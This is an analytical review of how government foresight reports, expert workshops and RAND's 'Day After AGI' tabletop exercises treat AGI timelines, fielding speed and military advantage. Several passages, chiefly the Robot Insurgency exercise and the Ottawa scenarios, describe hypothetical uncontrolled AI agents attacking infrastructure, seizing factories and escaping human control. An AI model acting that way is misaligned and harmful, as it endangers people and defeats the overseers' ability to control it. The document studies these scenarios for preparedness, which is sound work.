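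The axes could instead be capability pace and fielding pace. AGI would arrive in either 2030 or 2045, and the fielding delays would stay at two and twelve years, as in the earlier example.

| | Two years to field | Twelve years to field |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2030 | Military effect in 2032 | Military effect in 2042 |
| AGI in 2045 | Military effect in 2047 | Military effect in 2057 |

A warship that enters service in 2035 and lasts 30 years would face AGI-equipped enemies from its first day in one corner of the new grid and only after 22 years in another. The planner now has to consider whether the ship can take new software, and whether to buy fewer ships or replace them sooner. But the grid leaves out whether the great powers are cooperating, which matters just as much to a navy. AGI arrives in 2030 in half of the boxes, but this doesn't mean the probability of that is 50 percent.

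The ministry's five longer scenarios, which it calls pathways, have the same gap. Each comes with a list of signs that the world is heading that way, such as new members joining NATO or the dollar losing its leading position. Of the 41 signs, three concern rules or standards for technology, and none mentions AI. An analyst who watched for all of them could miss an intelligence explosion until it had already changed the balance of power. Wargame designers face a similar choice when they write the opening crisis, because it is hard for players to bring back whatever the premise leaves out.

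### A judgement about the present

American intelligence agencies also publish a yearly assessment of threats to the United States. The *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published on 18 March 2026, gives one set of judgements, with no alternative futures. It carries more official weight than *Global Trends 2040*. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that she was presenting the agencies' assessments and not her own views (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). *Global Trends 2040* came with a notice that it gave only the National Intelligence Council's perspective and was not the coordinated view of the intelligence community.

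US intelligence agencies identified AI and quantum computing as central to national security and China as the most prominent competitor, according to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) adds that the agencies noted AI's use in combat but left out disinformation. A year earlier, NATO's scientists had listed the loss of public trust as one of their six trends and named AI-generated falsehoods as a leading cause.

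People can check such judgements much sooner than a scenario for 2055. For instance, the claim that AI is in use in combat is correct, as Maven shows. But a statement that AI matters now is compatible with both the view that change will be gradual and the view that it will be sudden.

### What happened after the older reports

Earlier editions of *Global Trends* had included scenarios with a pandemic, but after COVID-19 the National Intelligence Council conceded that it had "lacked a full picture" of how disruptive one could be. The full text of the British ministry's latest edition, *GST 7* (2024), similarly notes that in 2018 many people thought the world economy too interconnected for states to risk war. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than four years later.

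The best evidence of how quickly AI scenarios become outdated comes from the Government Office for Science, which made its first set in 2023 and had to redo them within three years. The office replaced "AI Disappoints", a scenario in the original *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, with "Slow Burn", explaining that AI was now unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It also cut another scenario's capability score from 3 to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown. The office did not publish the first set until April 2025, when AI companies had already moved on from chatbots to systems that reason through problems and carry out tasks by themselves.

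The new lower limit may already be too low. In Slow Burn, AI in 2030 is still poor at producing novel insights, yet by late 2026 leading systems were producing original mathematics. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so progress there does not rule out a slowdown in other kinds of work. Still, the revisions suggest the same tendency to underestimate the speed of AI progress that the advisory panels showed.

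Foresight practitioners would object to this kind of scoring because a scenario is not a forecast. The Government Office for Science calls its scenarios tools for exploring uncertainty, and the National Intelligence Council says its aim is to help people "prepare for an array of possible futures". *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the organisers of a scenario workshop for the Canadian government, takes the same position. On this view, a scenario that never happens can still succeed if it led someone to fix a weak plan.

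The reply is fair for single scenarios. The office had one scenario in which AI disappointed and four in which it did well, so it would be unfair to criticize the office because the first did not happen. But the reply is not a defense of a set of scenarios that covers too narrow a range, or of the many unqualified statements about trends that surround them. A wide enough range doesn't guarantee good preparation either. The council had imagined a pandemic years before COVID-19, and the disruption still surprised it.

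## Expert workshops and roundtables on AGI and national security

Workshop organisers often use the same kind of scenarios as foresight analysts, but they also report what invited experts said about those scenarios. Five meetings between 2023 and 2025 are closely relevant to AGI and military power. Organisers published summaries of four, and a funder who attended the fifth wrote about it.

*Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) summarises a two-day workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. The laboratory's Center for Global Security Research ran seven panels and gave each a list of questions, including "How useful is the last decade as a guide to the next decade?"

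In Ottawa, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, worked with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, on a workshop. Two CIGI researchers wrote the workshop's report, *AI National Security Scenarios*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) covers a roundtable in the US Capitol, where three panels discussed what AGI is, whether the United States needs a grand strategy for it, and competition with China. Members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu took part.

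The other two meetings each addressed a narrower question. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, asked how far AI could automate AI research. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked how to stop encounters between uncrewed weapons from starting a war.

| Meeting | Hosts | Participants | Reading sent in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
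| Washington, about September 2023 | CNAS | Number not published; officials, officers, diplomats, scholars, AI experts | Draft paper on avoiding accidental war |
| Livermore, 17–18 January 2024 | Center for Global Security Research | More than 50, from policy, the military, science and think tanks in the US and allied countries | None mentioned |
| Ottawa, 26 March 2025 | CIGI and the Privy Council Office | About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives | Background paper with scenarios for 2030 |
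| CSET, July 2025 | CSET | Number not published; AI companies, government, academia, civil society | None mentioned |
| US Capitol, 18 September 2025 | Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute | About 80, from government, security institutions, academia, industry and civil society | Three papers by a Federation analyst |

### How long rapid progress might last

Participants at Livermore compared the previous few years of AI to a paradigm shift in science. The first panel agreed that AI would become a general-purpose technology, in use almost everywhere, sooner than people had expected. Panelists agreed less about the early 2030s. Training costs were climbing (GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million), the largest models needed more and more electricity, and chipmakers were approaching physical limits on shrinking components. The panel thought rapid growth might continue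 into the 2030s and then slow. Buchanan and colleagues report no estimate of when AGI might arrive.

Progress is less likely to slow if AI can take over the work of improving AI. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that CSET's participants with strong views on this expected either rapid progress to AI far more capable than people or a plateau with AI still falling short of people in some important areas.

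The two groups often misunderstood each other because they pictured automation differently. People who expect an explosion picture the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe, in which AI makes research 20 percent faster at first, then ten times as fast, then a hundred times as fast. The loop would die out if *r*, the returns to research effort, were below 1.

Another reason to expect a limit is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If writing code and running experiments take 80 percent of research time and AI reduces that time to nothing, the remaining 20 percent still takes as long as before, so research goes five times as fast and better coding cannot make it any faster. Researchers might also keep discovering new kinds of work that only people can do, in which case progress could be very fast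 but people would remain central to it.

New data may not settle the argument over how fast AI will progress. In 2025 leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. The growing share of research tasks that AI can do is also ambiguous, because those tasks may be the easiest to specify and check. According to CSET, some observers see the beginnings of full automation where others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

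For armed forces, it also matters whether an AI that can do AI research can do much else. Some participants thought it obviously could. Others thought companies would first need costly data from each new field and time for trial and error. Such a delay would give governments a chance to respond. Without it, the first visible sign of an intelligence explosion might be the sudden appearance of very capable systems that a company had developed in secret. Toner and colleagues report broad consensus that an explosion is possible and that preparations should start now, but participants disagreed widely about how likely it is.

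Speakers at the Capitol used "AGI" to mean different things. One meant "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power. Another meant "deception machines" that would leave governments and armed forces in a lasting fog of war, and a third meant a system able to "automate the process of automation".

The organisers write that some people expect AGI within this decade, some expect it in ten to twenty years, and others think the idea is too incoherent or distant to plan for. These views appear under the heading "What We Heard", but the footnotes for the two timelines cite published statements, so readers cannot tell whether anyone at the roundtable held either view. The earlier estimate comes from an interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Politico published a week after the roundtable. The later one comes from a December 2024 social media post by Gary Marcus, a prominent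 critic of the AI industry.

### How quickly armed forces might use AI

The Livermore participants thought it too early to identify immediate national security uses for large language models. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the models' invented answers and vulnerability to attack would prevent the US government from building them into national security missions. By 2026, however, the Maven targeting software included a large language model.

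NSCAI had made the opposite mistake with its 2025 deadline. Both mistakes were possible because adding a language model to existing software is much easier than reorganising a whole department.

The Livermore participants also took seriously a second-mover advantage, in which a country gains by copying others. Russia might get many of the benefits of American or Chinese advances at a fraction of the cost, although it might also stay permanently behind. Iran had become an important drone exporter, and Turkey a leading drone builder. These cases are evidence against a lasting first-mover advantage in ordinary military technology, but they are less informative about an intelligence explosion, in which a follower might have only months to catch up.

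Panelists at the Capitol likewise thought competitiveness might depend more on using AI widely than on building the most advanced model first. They contrasted Silicon Valley's interest in AGI with China's "AI Plus" policy. One advance paper, by Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, gives the policy's target as 90 percent adoption across the economy by 2030. That target is civilian, and an army may adopt AI more slowly than a factory.

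The panelists were also sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended ten months earlier. The original project was secret and under tight government control, whereas private companies around the world lead AI research and much of it is open.

A group in Ottawa discussed a scenario in which AI had almost stopped improving. One participant said that adoption would still "entirely change the national security landscape". The group also worried that institutional inertia would cause security services to miss the change. The discussion is useful because it separates how fast AI is fielded from how fast it improves, which most exercises let vary together.

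### Two accounts of the Ottawa workshop

CIGI's researchers are unusually open about how they compiled their report. The executive summary combines the workshop discussions with background literature. The middle of the report adapts the paper participants received beforehand, and an appendix records what participants said, so readers can check the organisers' conclusions against the discussion.

The organisers began with five paths for AI capability up to 2030, ranging from a stall to ASI. They combined these with two levels of human control over AI and three patterns of competition, with many, a few or only one leading developer. They chose five of the 30 resulting combinations as scenarios, favouring extreme ones, which they considered more challenging and more neglected.

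AI stalls in one of the five scenarios and stays just short of AGI in another. The other three have ASI by 2030. Rival companies or states control their own ASIs in one of these, a single company or state controls the only ASI in another, and nobody can control ASI in the last. The organisers left out futures in which AI stops at AGI, because they thought many fast copies of an AGI would soon produce ASI. They included controllable ASI, which they considered highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

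| Subject | Executive summary | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | AGI or ASI could arrive within five years, "possibly as little as 1–2 years" | No dates from participants |
| Limits on development | Nobody should build AGI or ASI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable | International agreements to avoid uncontrolled ASI |
| Arms control | Leading AI powers should make agreements | Many calls for agreements, but one participant said "Mutual disarmament will not happen" |
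| False beliefs about a rival's AI | Not discussed | Could cause conflict even if no ASI exists |

The organisers' "overarching finding" is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or ASI in the next five years. Participants called for such preparation in the closing session, but the organisers had already set every scenario in 2030, and the appendix contains no participant's estimate of when AGI might arrive. The dates are therefore evidence of what the two authors think, not of what the about 30 officials and researchers expected. The authors also argue that even a five percent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would justify planning, which is a reasonable argument but not a forecast.

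The proposed limit on development is also broader in the executive summary, which lists it among the recommendations that participants raised and applies it to AGI as well as ASI. In the closest passage in the appendix, the group discussing uncontrollable ASI wanted international agreements to avoid that outcome. Someone may have proposed the broader limit without the note-takers recording it.

Some participants questioned the assumption in the organisers' scenarios that anyone who controlled an ASI would be effectively omnipotent over anyone who did not. In the discussion of a single American ASI, participants objected that supply chains, energy and cost would limit what it could do, and that many global problems persist for lack of political will, which an ASI would not necessarily supply. In the closing session, several people suggested looking for an ASI's weaknesses instead of assuming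 it would be unbeatable.

This mild rejection of the premise bears directly on whether ASI would bring sudden military dominance, but the executive summary omits it.

The published scenarios also differ somewhat from the versions participants read. They compare AI in 2030 with AI in 2026, and they cite papers that appeared after the workshop.

### Arguments without numbers

Workshop summaries are useful for showing the range of arguments. In the discussion of a single American ASI, multiple participants named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, perhaps because a rival would attack before the gap in power grew too large. Some also thought that merely believing ASI existed could start a conflict, a danger officials can plan for regardless of how many participants raised it.

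It is much harder to tell how many people held each view, because the Livermore, Ottawa and Capitol summaries report no votes and use words such as "some", "several" and "many". "Several" of the 80 people at the Capitol could mean four or fifteen. The Ottawa appendix covers seven separate scenario discussions, because the organisers split two of the scenarios by who controlled the ASI. If each of the 30 participants joined only one discussion, the average group had about four people, and "some participants" might mean two.

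Workshop summaries can also leave unclear what participants agreed on. Buchanan and colleagues write that Livermore's nuclear panel concluded that AI "poses little risk to stability", but also that AI will upset nuclear stability if it makes a country's nuclear forces much less likely to survive a first strike. The panel may have been reassured only about current uses, since nobody had given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Or the speakers may have disagreed, and the seven people who prepared the summary may have kept both opinions.

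Organisers also decide what to leave out. The Federation of American Scientists calls part of its account a "curated interpretation" and says that participants do not necessarily endorse its policy options. It credits its co-host, the Future of Life Institute, with funding the work, but the page containing this credit mistakenly describes a different event, about AI and biology. A co-host that funds a meeting has an interest in what the summary emphasises, even if nobody alters the text.

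CSET disclosed somewhat more about who supported its findings. It named 14 authors and marked only six as organisers or lead drafters, so people beyond the core team publicly endorsed them. But it did not identify who belonged to which camp or how large each camp was.

### A workshop with little public record

CNAS does not appear to have published a summary of its 2023 workshop. None of the 24 items listed on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, is a workshop summary. The fullest public account is *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, written by an attendee from Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation. A Founders Pledge fund gave CNAS $100,000 for the project, and Founders Pledge advised another fund to give the same amount.

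The Pentagon had just announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. CNAS looked further ahead, to developments 5 to 15 years away. Its draft paper was about confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or agreed signals, which make accidental war less likely. Participants considered, for example, whether states should promise that their armed autonomous systems would never fire first.

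Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, then ran an exercise set in 2030 in which American and Chinese forces, both with large numbers of autonomous systems, confronted each other in the South China Sea. Several groups imagined how the crisis would unfold depending on which confidence-building measures the two countries had already adopted.

Founders Pledge reports only that the exercise revealed areas for improvement in the draft paper. It does not report the groups' decisions, though comparing them could have shown which measures participants thought would slow escalation. The opening dinner with a senior US official was off the record. The public therefore has no evidence from this workshop about how fast its participants expected AI to change war.

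### Disagreement in signed papers

In 2025, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND commissioned five papers from six named experts. The collection's editors let the experts choose their own definitions of AGI (Kreps et al.).

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She thinks the greatest danger is a long approach to it, because states that cannot tell how close their rivals are will assume the worst. A faster and more visible approach might be safer. She adds that AGI could help leaders avoid war by simulating how a rival would interpret their actions.

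Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He considers speed dangerous because competition encourages companies to neglect safety. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. The Cold War powers had years to develop stable deterrence, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

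Definitions explain only part of the gap between these dates. Brundage leaves out robotics, but he intends his forecast to hold for almost any reasonable definition of AGI. He also expected AI to surpass people in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That forecast was probably too early, although AI has since done original work in mathematics.

Brundage expects AGI soonest and fears rapid progress, while Kreps expects it much later and welcomes speed. Both might therefore prefer a ten-year path to the one they expect, since it would be slower than Brundage's forecast and faster than Kreps's. An anonymous summary might have reported only that estimates ranged from two to thirty years and that experts disagreed about whether speed was dangerous, without linking each author's forecast to their view of speed.

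James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and he writes that his argument does not depend critically on when AGI arrives. A first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons would require an enormous number of things to go right, in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The rival could also use decoys or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. A general could choose a route of attack by flipping a coin in private, and an AI could not predict the result without detailed information about the toss. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological weapons.

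Fearon's argument is a strong objection to the idea that the first state to reach AGI could dominate all others, but it concerns what AGI could actually do. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it might still attack first. Some participants in Ottawa made a similar point. Mueller adds that a state could protect its AGI facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rivals by sharing information or technology.

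Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control would work, because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart and inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable.

Six authors are too few to show what experts in general think, and many serving officials who can speak at a closed meeting would find it hard to sign such a paper. But readers can see which views each author combines and can check the forecasts later, including Brundage's main forecast at the end of 2027.

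## RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND, which helped to commission the papers by Kreps, Brundage and the others, also runs tabletop exercises in which players advise a president during a crisis. The players have to decide what the president should do, whereas an expert can argue in a paper that AGI would give one country a lasting military lead without deciding how anyone should respond. The players' advice shows which beliefs about speed and military advantage affect decisions.

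### From nuclear weapons to computer networks

RAND researchers used a method called "The Day After" to study the spread of nuclear weapons and then, in 1995, attacks through computer networks, which officials called information warfare. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs of the exercise over five months with senior national security officials and people from telecommunications and information systems companies. Players faced a conflict with Iran over a threat to Saudi Arabia, set around the year 2000, in which network attacks could also reach the United States.

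Information warfare was then new, technical and poorly defined, much as AGI is now. Molander and colleagues looked for statistical agreement among the players on how serious the threat was and found none. But they noticed that players almost always came to see the problem as more serious during the exercise. The same had happened to the researchers, who kept finding problems that nobody knew how to solve.

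Players in the 1995 exercises may have learned how exposed American networks were. But spending a few hours on a crisis in which everything goes wrong could make almost anyone more worried, whatever the size of the threat. The results are consistent with both explanations. If the AGI exercises have the same effect, officials may leave expecting faster and more dangerous change than when they arrived.

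The organisers in 1995 also wrote one of their own ideas into the exercise, a protected minimum of information systems, laws and tax incentives that would keep the country running through a major attack. Players found the idea very attractive but weren't sure how to achieve it, and it went into the recommendations. Nobody can tell whether the players would have thought of it themselves. The same doubt applies to the AGI exercises, in which players discuss courses of action RAND has prepared.

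### How a session works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version in detail. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours and need no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds it. Some groups drop the roles and draw on their own experience instead.

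In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis, using invented intelligence reports and news. The players ask questions, discuss what the government should aim for and recommend a response. The expert then advances the scenario, usually making the crisis worse, and the players respond again and reconsider their earlier advice. Some groups finish by working out what the government could have done earlier to prevent or soften the crisis. RAND sets the crisis 12 to 18 months after the session, in a world otherwise much like the present.

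A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts who watched the exercises then compare the notes from several runs and list key issues, capabilities and playbooks. A key issue is a judgement that the players' decisions depended on, such as who launched an attack. A capability is something the government would want to have ready, such as a team that can trace an attack quickly. A playbook is a plan that officials write and check in advance, such as one for shutting down vulnerable power and water systems.

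Notetakers also record needs that a discussion implies but nobody states. This captures useful points from players who lack the technical vocabulary, but some items on RAND's lists may therefore have come from an analyst rather than a player.

Smith and colleagues chose crises because they doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They argue that the possible effects are so large and uncertain that policy will probably develop through incidents that demand a response. However, a two-hour crisis exercise can't easily represent one of the main possibilities, that AI shifts the balance of power over 20 years, because such a gradual shift may never force the Principals Committee to meet.

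Rich Girven of RAND, writing around October 2025, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios over the previous year, with more than 1,400 player hours. That averages 13 or 14 players per run and fewer than six runs per scenario. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total at "hundreds of immersive simulations", without a breakdown by scenario.

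RAND has published findings from these exercises:

| Exercise | Runs | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme to reach AGI, and a US company claims to have it already |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | AI agents outside anyone's control attack machines and infrastructure |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes, and others race to acquire similar weapons |
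| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 in all | Advanced AI disrupts the economy and society |
| European cyber misuse exercises | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks |

### Two Moonshots

The Two Moonshots scenario bears most directly on military advantage. Players first hear from US intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). The programme is close to a Chinese version of the Manhattan Project that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged on Congress in 2024. In turn two, a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and it asks for direct government support.

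Players can doubt both claims, because the 12 months is only Beijing's target and the company has an interest in exaggerating what it has built. Few scenarios give players this much room to reject the premise. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can stay in character and advise the president that the Chinese programme will fail.

Predd and colleagues report that players recognised the need to judge whether the technical claims were true, but the published summary doesn't include how many players believed them. The exercise is therefore evidence that beliefs about timing affected the advice, but it doesn't establish when the players expected AGI.

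Players also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. All of these steps would speed up the development of AI capabilities but do little to help armed forces use AGI once it existed, which is where Horowitz worries the United States will lag.

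### First-mover advantage and aggressive advice

The players disagreed about what the United States would lose if China reached AGI first. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI development but make conflict with China more likely.

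An example with invented numbers shows why this belief matters so much. Suppose that sabotaging Chinese data centres would cut the chance of China reaching AGI first from 50 to 30 percent, but would add a 5 percent risk of war. The sabotage would be four times as likely to stop China from coming first as to cause a war, so it makes sense only if coming second would be more than a quarter as bad as the war. Even if two players agree on these odds, one who expects the United States to catch up within months will advise the president against the plan, while one who thinks China could dominate the United States permanently may well advise in favour of it.

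Concern about the safety of AI led to more cooperative advice. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente, or working understanding, with China. Some people believe both that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest and that a rush to build it could end in catastrophe. They have to decide which danger is worse.

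The advice also depended on how much time players thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. If AGI is whatever passes the company's test, it has arrived by turn two and the president has to act now, but if it means AI that can do all human cognitive work, the company may still be years away. The centre that runs the exercises says in RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* that it is building common ground that goes "beyond definitional disagreements". That will be hard to do in a crisis if the amount of time officials have, whether a week or a decade, depends on the definition.

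Predd and colleagues describe beliefs about first-mover advantage as motivating the recommendations. That is plausible, but policy preferences could also have shaped the beliefs. An official who already favors confronting China has a reason to believe that AGI will be decisive, because the belief justifies the policy. Notes of a discussion can show that people who held one opinion also held the other, but they are poor evidence of which opinion came first.

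RAND could find out by giving groups different briefings. Some would hear that intelligence agencies expect the first country's lead to last ten years, and others that rivals will catch up in six months. RAND would have to compare whole groups rather than individuals, because people in one room influence one another. Six groups would barely be enough. If three groups heard each briefing, and three of the six would choose the aggressive option whatever they heard, chance alone would give all three of those groups the ten-year briefing one time in 20.

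The players treated first-mover advantage as an open question. They wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage and what long-term benefits would come from using it. The US-China Commission had already assumed such an advantage when it recommended a race.

Such an assessment would have to cover how quickly each country's forces can put AI to use, as well as how quickly its AI capabilities advance. If the United States reached AGI a year before China but its forces needed two years to put it to use, and China's forces needed only one, both countries would have AGI in military service at the same time. Analysts could start much of this work now, for example by studying how quickly each country's forces have adopted earlier AI systems.

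### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems in Los Angeles. The attack has killed 26 people, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. A week later in the story, players learn that autonomous AI agents were responsible. Nobody controls these agents or knows their goals, and they have begun to take over factories.

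According to Smith and colleagues, the right response depended on who was behind the attack, and especially on whether China was.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favored | What it would mean for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
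| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Needed partner |

Players thought these responses were largely incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to cooperate closely against a rogue AI. If officials guessed wrong in the first week, they might lose a partner they would need in the second. All four groups therefore wanted faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks, and wanted Washington and Beijing to set up a back channel before any crisis.

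So speed can be dangerous even if AI gives no country a military advantage. An attack can do damage faster than investigators can explain it, and a government under pressure to act before they do has to rely on what it already believes about its rivals. In 1995, Molander and colleagues raised the same problem with network attacks, warning that the United States might not know when an attack was under way or who was behind it.

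Players in 2025 favored shutdowns more than players in 1995 did. The 1995 players broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defense, and some doubted that it was even possible in a crisis. In 2025, all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, although they too doubted that the government could do it. The scenarios may explain the difference, since switching off a hijacked delivery robot is much less disruptive than switching off a telephone network.

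In turn two, every group also wanted to attack the rogue AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Some players in every group argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defenses, and they wanted a plan for continuing AI research during the attack. This suggests that even a disaster caused by AI might not persuade governments to slow down, because some officials would see better AI as the remedy.

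Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. RAND's scenario made that conclusion hard to avoid, because the agents had already spread through computer systems worldwide by the time players learned of them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately emphasised loss of control because they thought the risk could be very large. The players' pessimism is little evidence of how likely such an event is or how soon it might come. The scenario was set in late 2025 and early 2026. No such attack happened then, but that doesn't count against the exercise, since nobody involved had predicted one.

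### Viruses, jobs and criminals

RAND's other exercises are less directly about military power. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of one exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus has escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire biological weapons made the same way.

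Players' recommendations depended partly on whether they saw AI as a force multiplier for biological threats, which would make existing programmes more effective, or as a game changer. This resembles the wider disagreement over whether change will be gradual or sudden. How quickly militaries field new technology could matter less here than it does for drones, because a small group with a dangerous virus doesn't need factories or a new doctrine. Fearon's worry about small groups having AGI is consistent with this.

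Players also debated how severe an attack would have to be before a state retaliated, and which threats might deter an attack. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. Surveillance also catches natural outbreaks, so it would be worth having almost regardless of when AI-made weapons arrive, and the players' choice is weak evidence of how soon they expected them.

The largest set of games was about the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and that existing safety nets might not be enough.

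Rapid job losses would mean that businesses were adopting AI much faster than they adopted electricity. Expecting such losses is only a weak reason to expect armed forces to adopt AI quickly too, because companies can replace software without the testing and approvals that slow the Pentagon. The players were also responding to a scenario in which AI had already caused severe disruption, so their warnings don't show how soon they expected it.

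*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and published research to examine what companies and civil society could do. Cibralic and her colleagues expect governments alone to be too slow, because technical progress is outpacing policy and regulation. They suggest, for example, that large buyers and insurers could reward AI developers for managing risks well. Because the paper combines its three kinds of evidence, readers can't easily tell how much of this came from the exercises.

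RAND has also used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In turn two, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government then lost the influence it had gained by dealing with a single company.

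The officials lost response time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They also found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis. Shamir and colleagues do not discuss whether AI would give any country a military advantage, but they add evidence that procedures outside the United States are slow too. The European officials also had an unusual reason to hesitate, since acting against FlowGPT meant admitting failure and damaging a company their own government had promoted as a strategic asset.

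RAND's researchers have said much less about a scenario called Cyber Surprise. Girven named it as the subject of a future report but did not describe its plot or results.

### What repeated runs can establish

Players in Washington, Berlin and Paris all found their governments too slow. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND's designers choose crises that move faster than governments normally do. A scenario with ten years between turns might have led players to complain about complacency instead. The reasons players gave for the delay are more informative, because the designers did not dictate them. In Robot Insurgency, for example, players could have blamed Congress or a shortage of money, but the reason they stressed most was not knowing who had attacked.

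Running a scenario several times also helps separate one group's habits from more general reactions. Smith and colleagues often state how many of the four Robot Insurgency groups raised a point, which is more than most workshop organisers do. All four wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure. Two discussed how the public would react, and neither agreed on whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Only one group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications needed to organise a response. That may be one of the most important observations in the exercise, and RAND would have missed it without that group.

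Repetition can't correct for whatever all the groups had in common. They read nearly the same scenario and considered similar courses of action. RAND analysts summarised their discussions, and some of the players were also RAND analysts. If the scenario exaggerates how fast an AI could spread, repeating the exercise a hundred times won't remove the exaggeration. The runs also weren't identical, because the organisers made small changes between sessions to sharpen the discussion, as their predecessors had in 1995.

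Smith and colleagues do not publish individual players' votes. They had no comparison group with a different scenario, and they did not measure players' opinions before and after the session. RAND's summaries of the other exercises don't include such figures either. These would be easy to collect. Before the first briefing, each player could privately write down a date for AGI, the number of years armed forces would need to use it, and the chance that the first country to reach it would keep a lasting military lead. Asking the same questions again at the end would take five minutes and would show whether AGI exercises raise people's fears as the 1995 exercises did.

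In future runs of Robot Insurgency, RAND may let players trace the attack quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure, to see whether these investments help. Girven writes that the exercises are revealing how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. To show that, RAND would need to run the same crisis at different speeds and agree on what counts as a good decision, but its published reports describe neither step.

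### A partial synthesis

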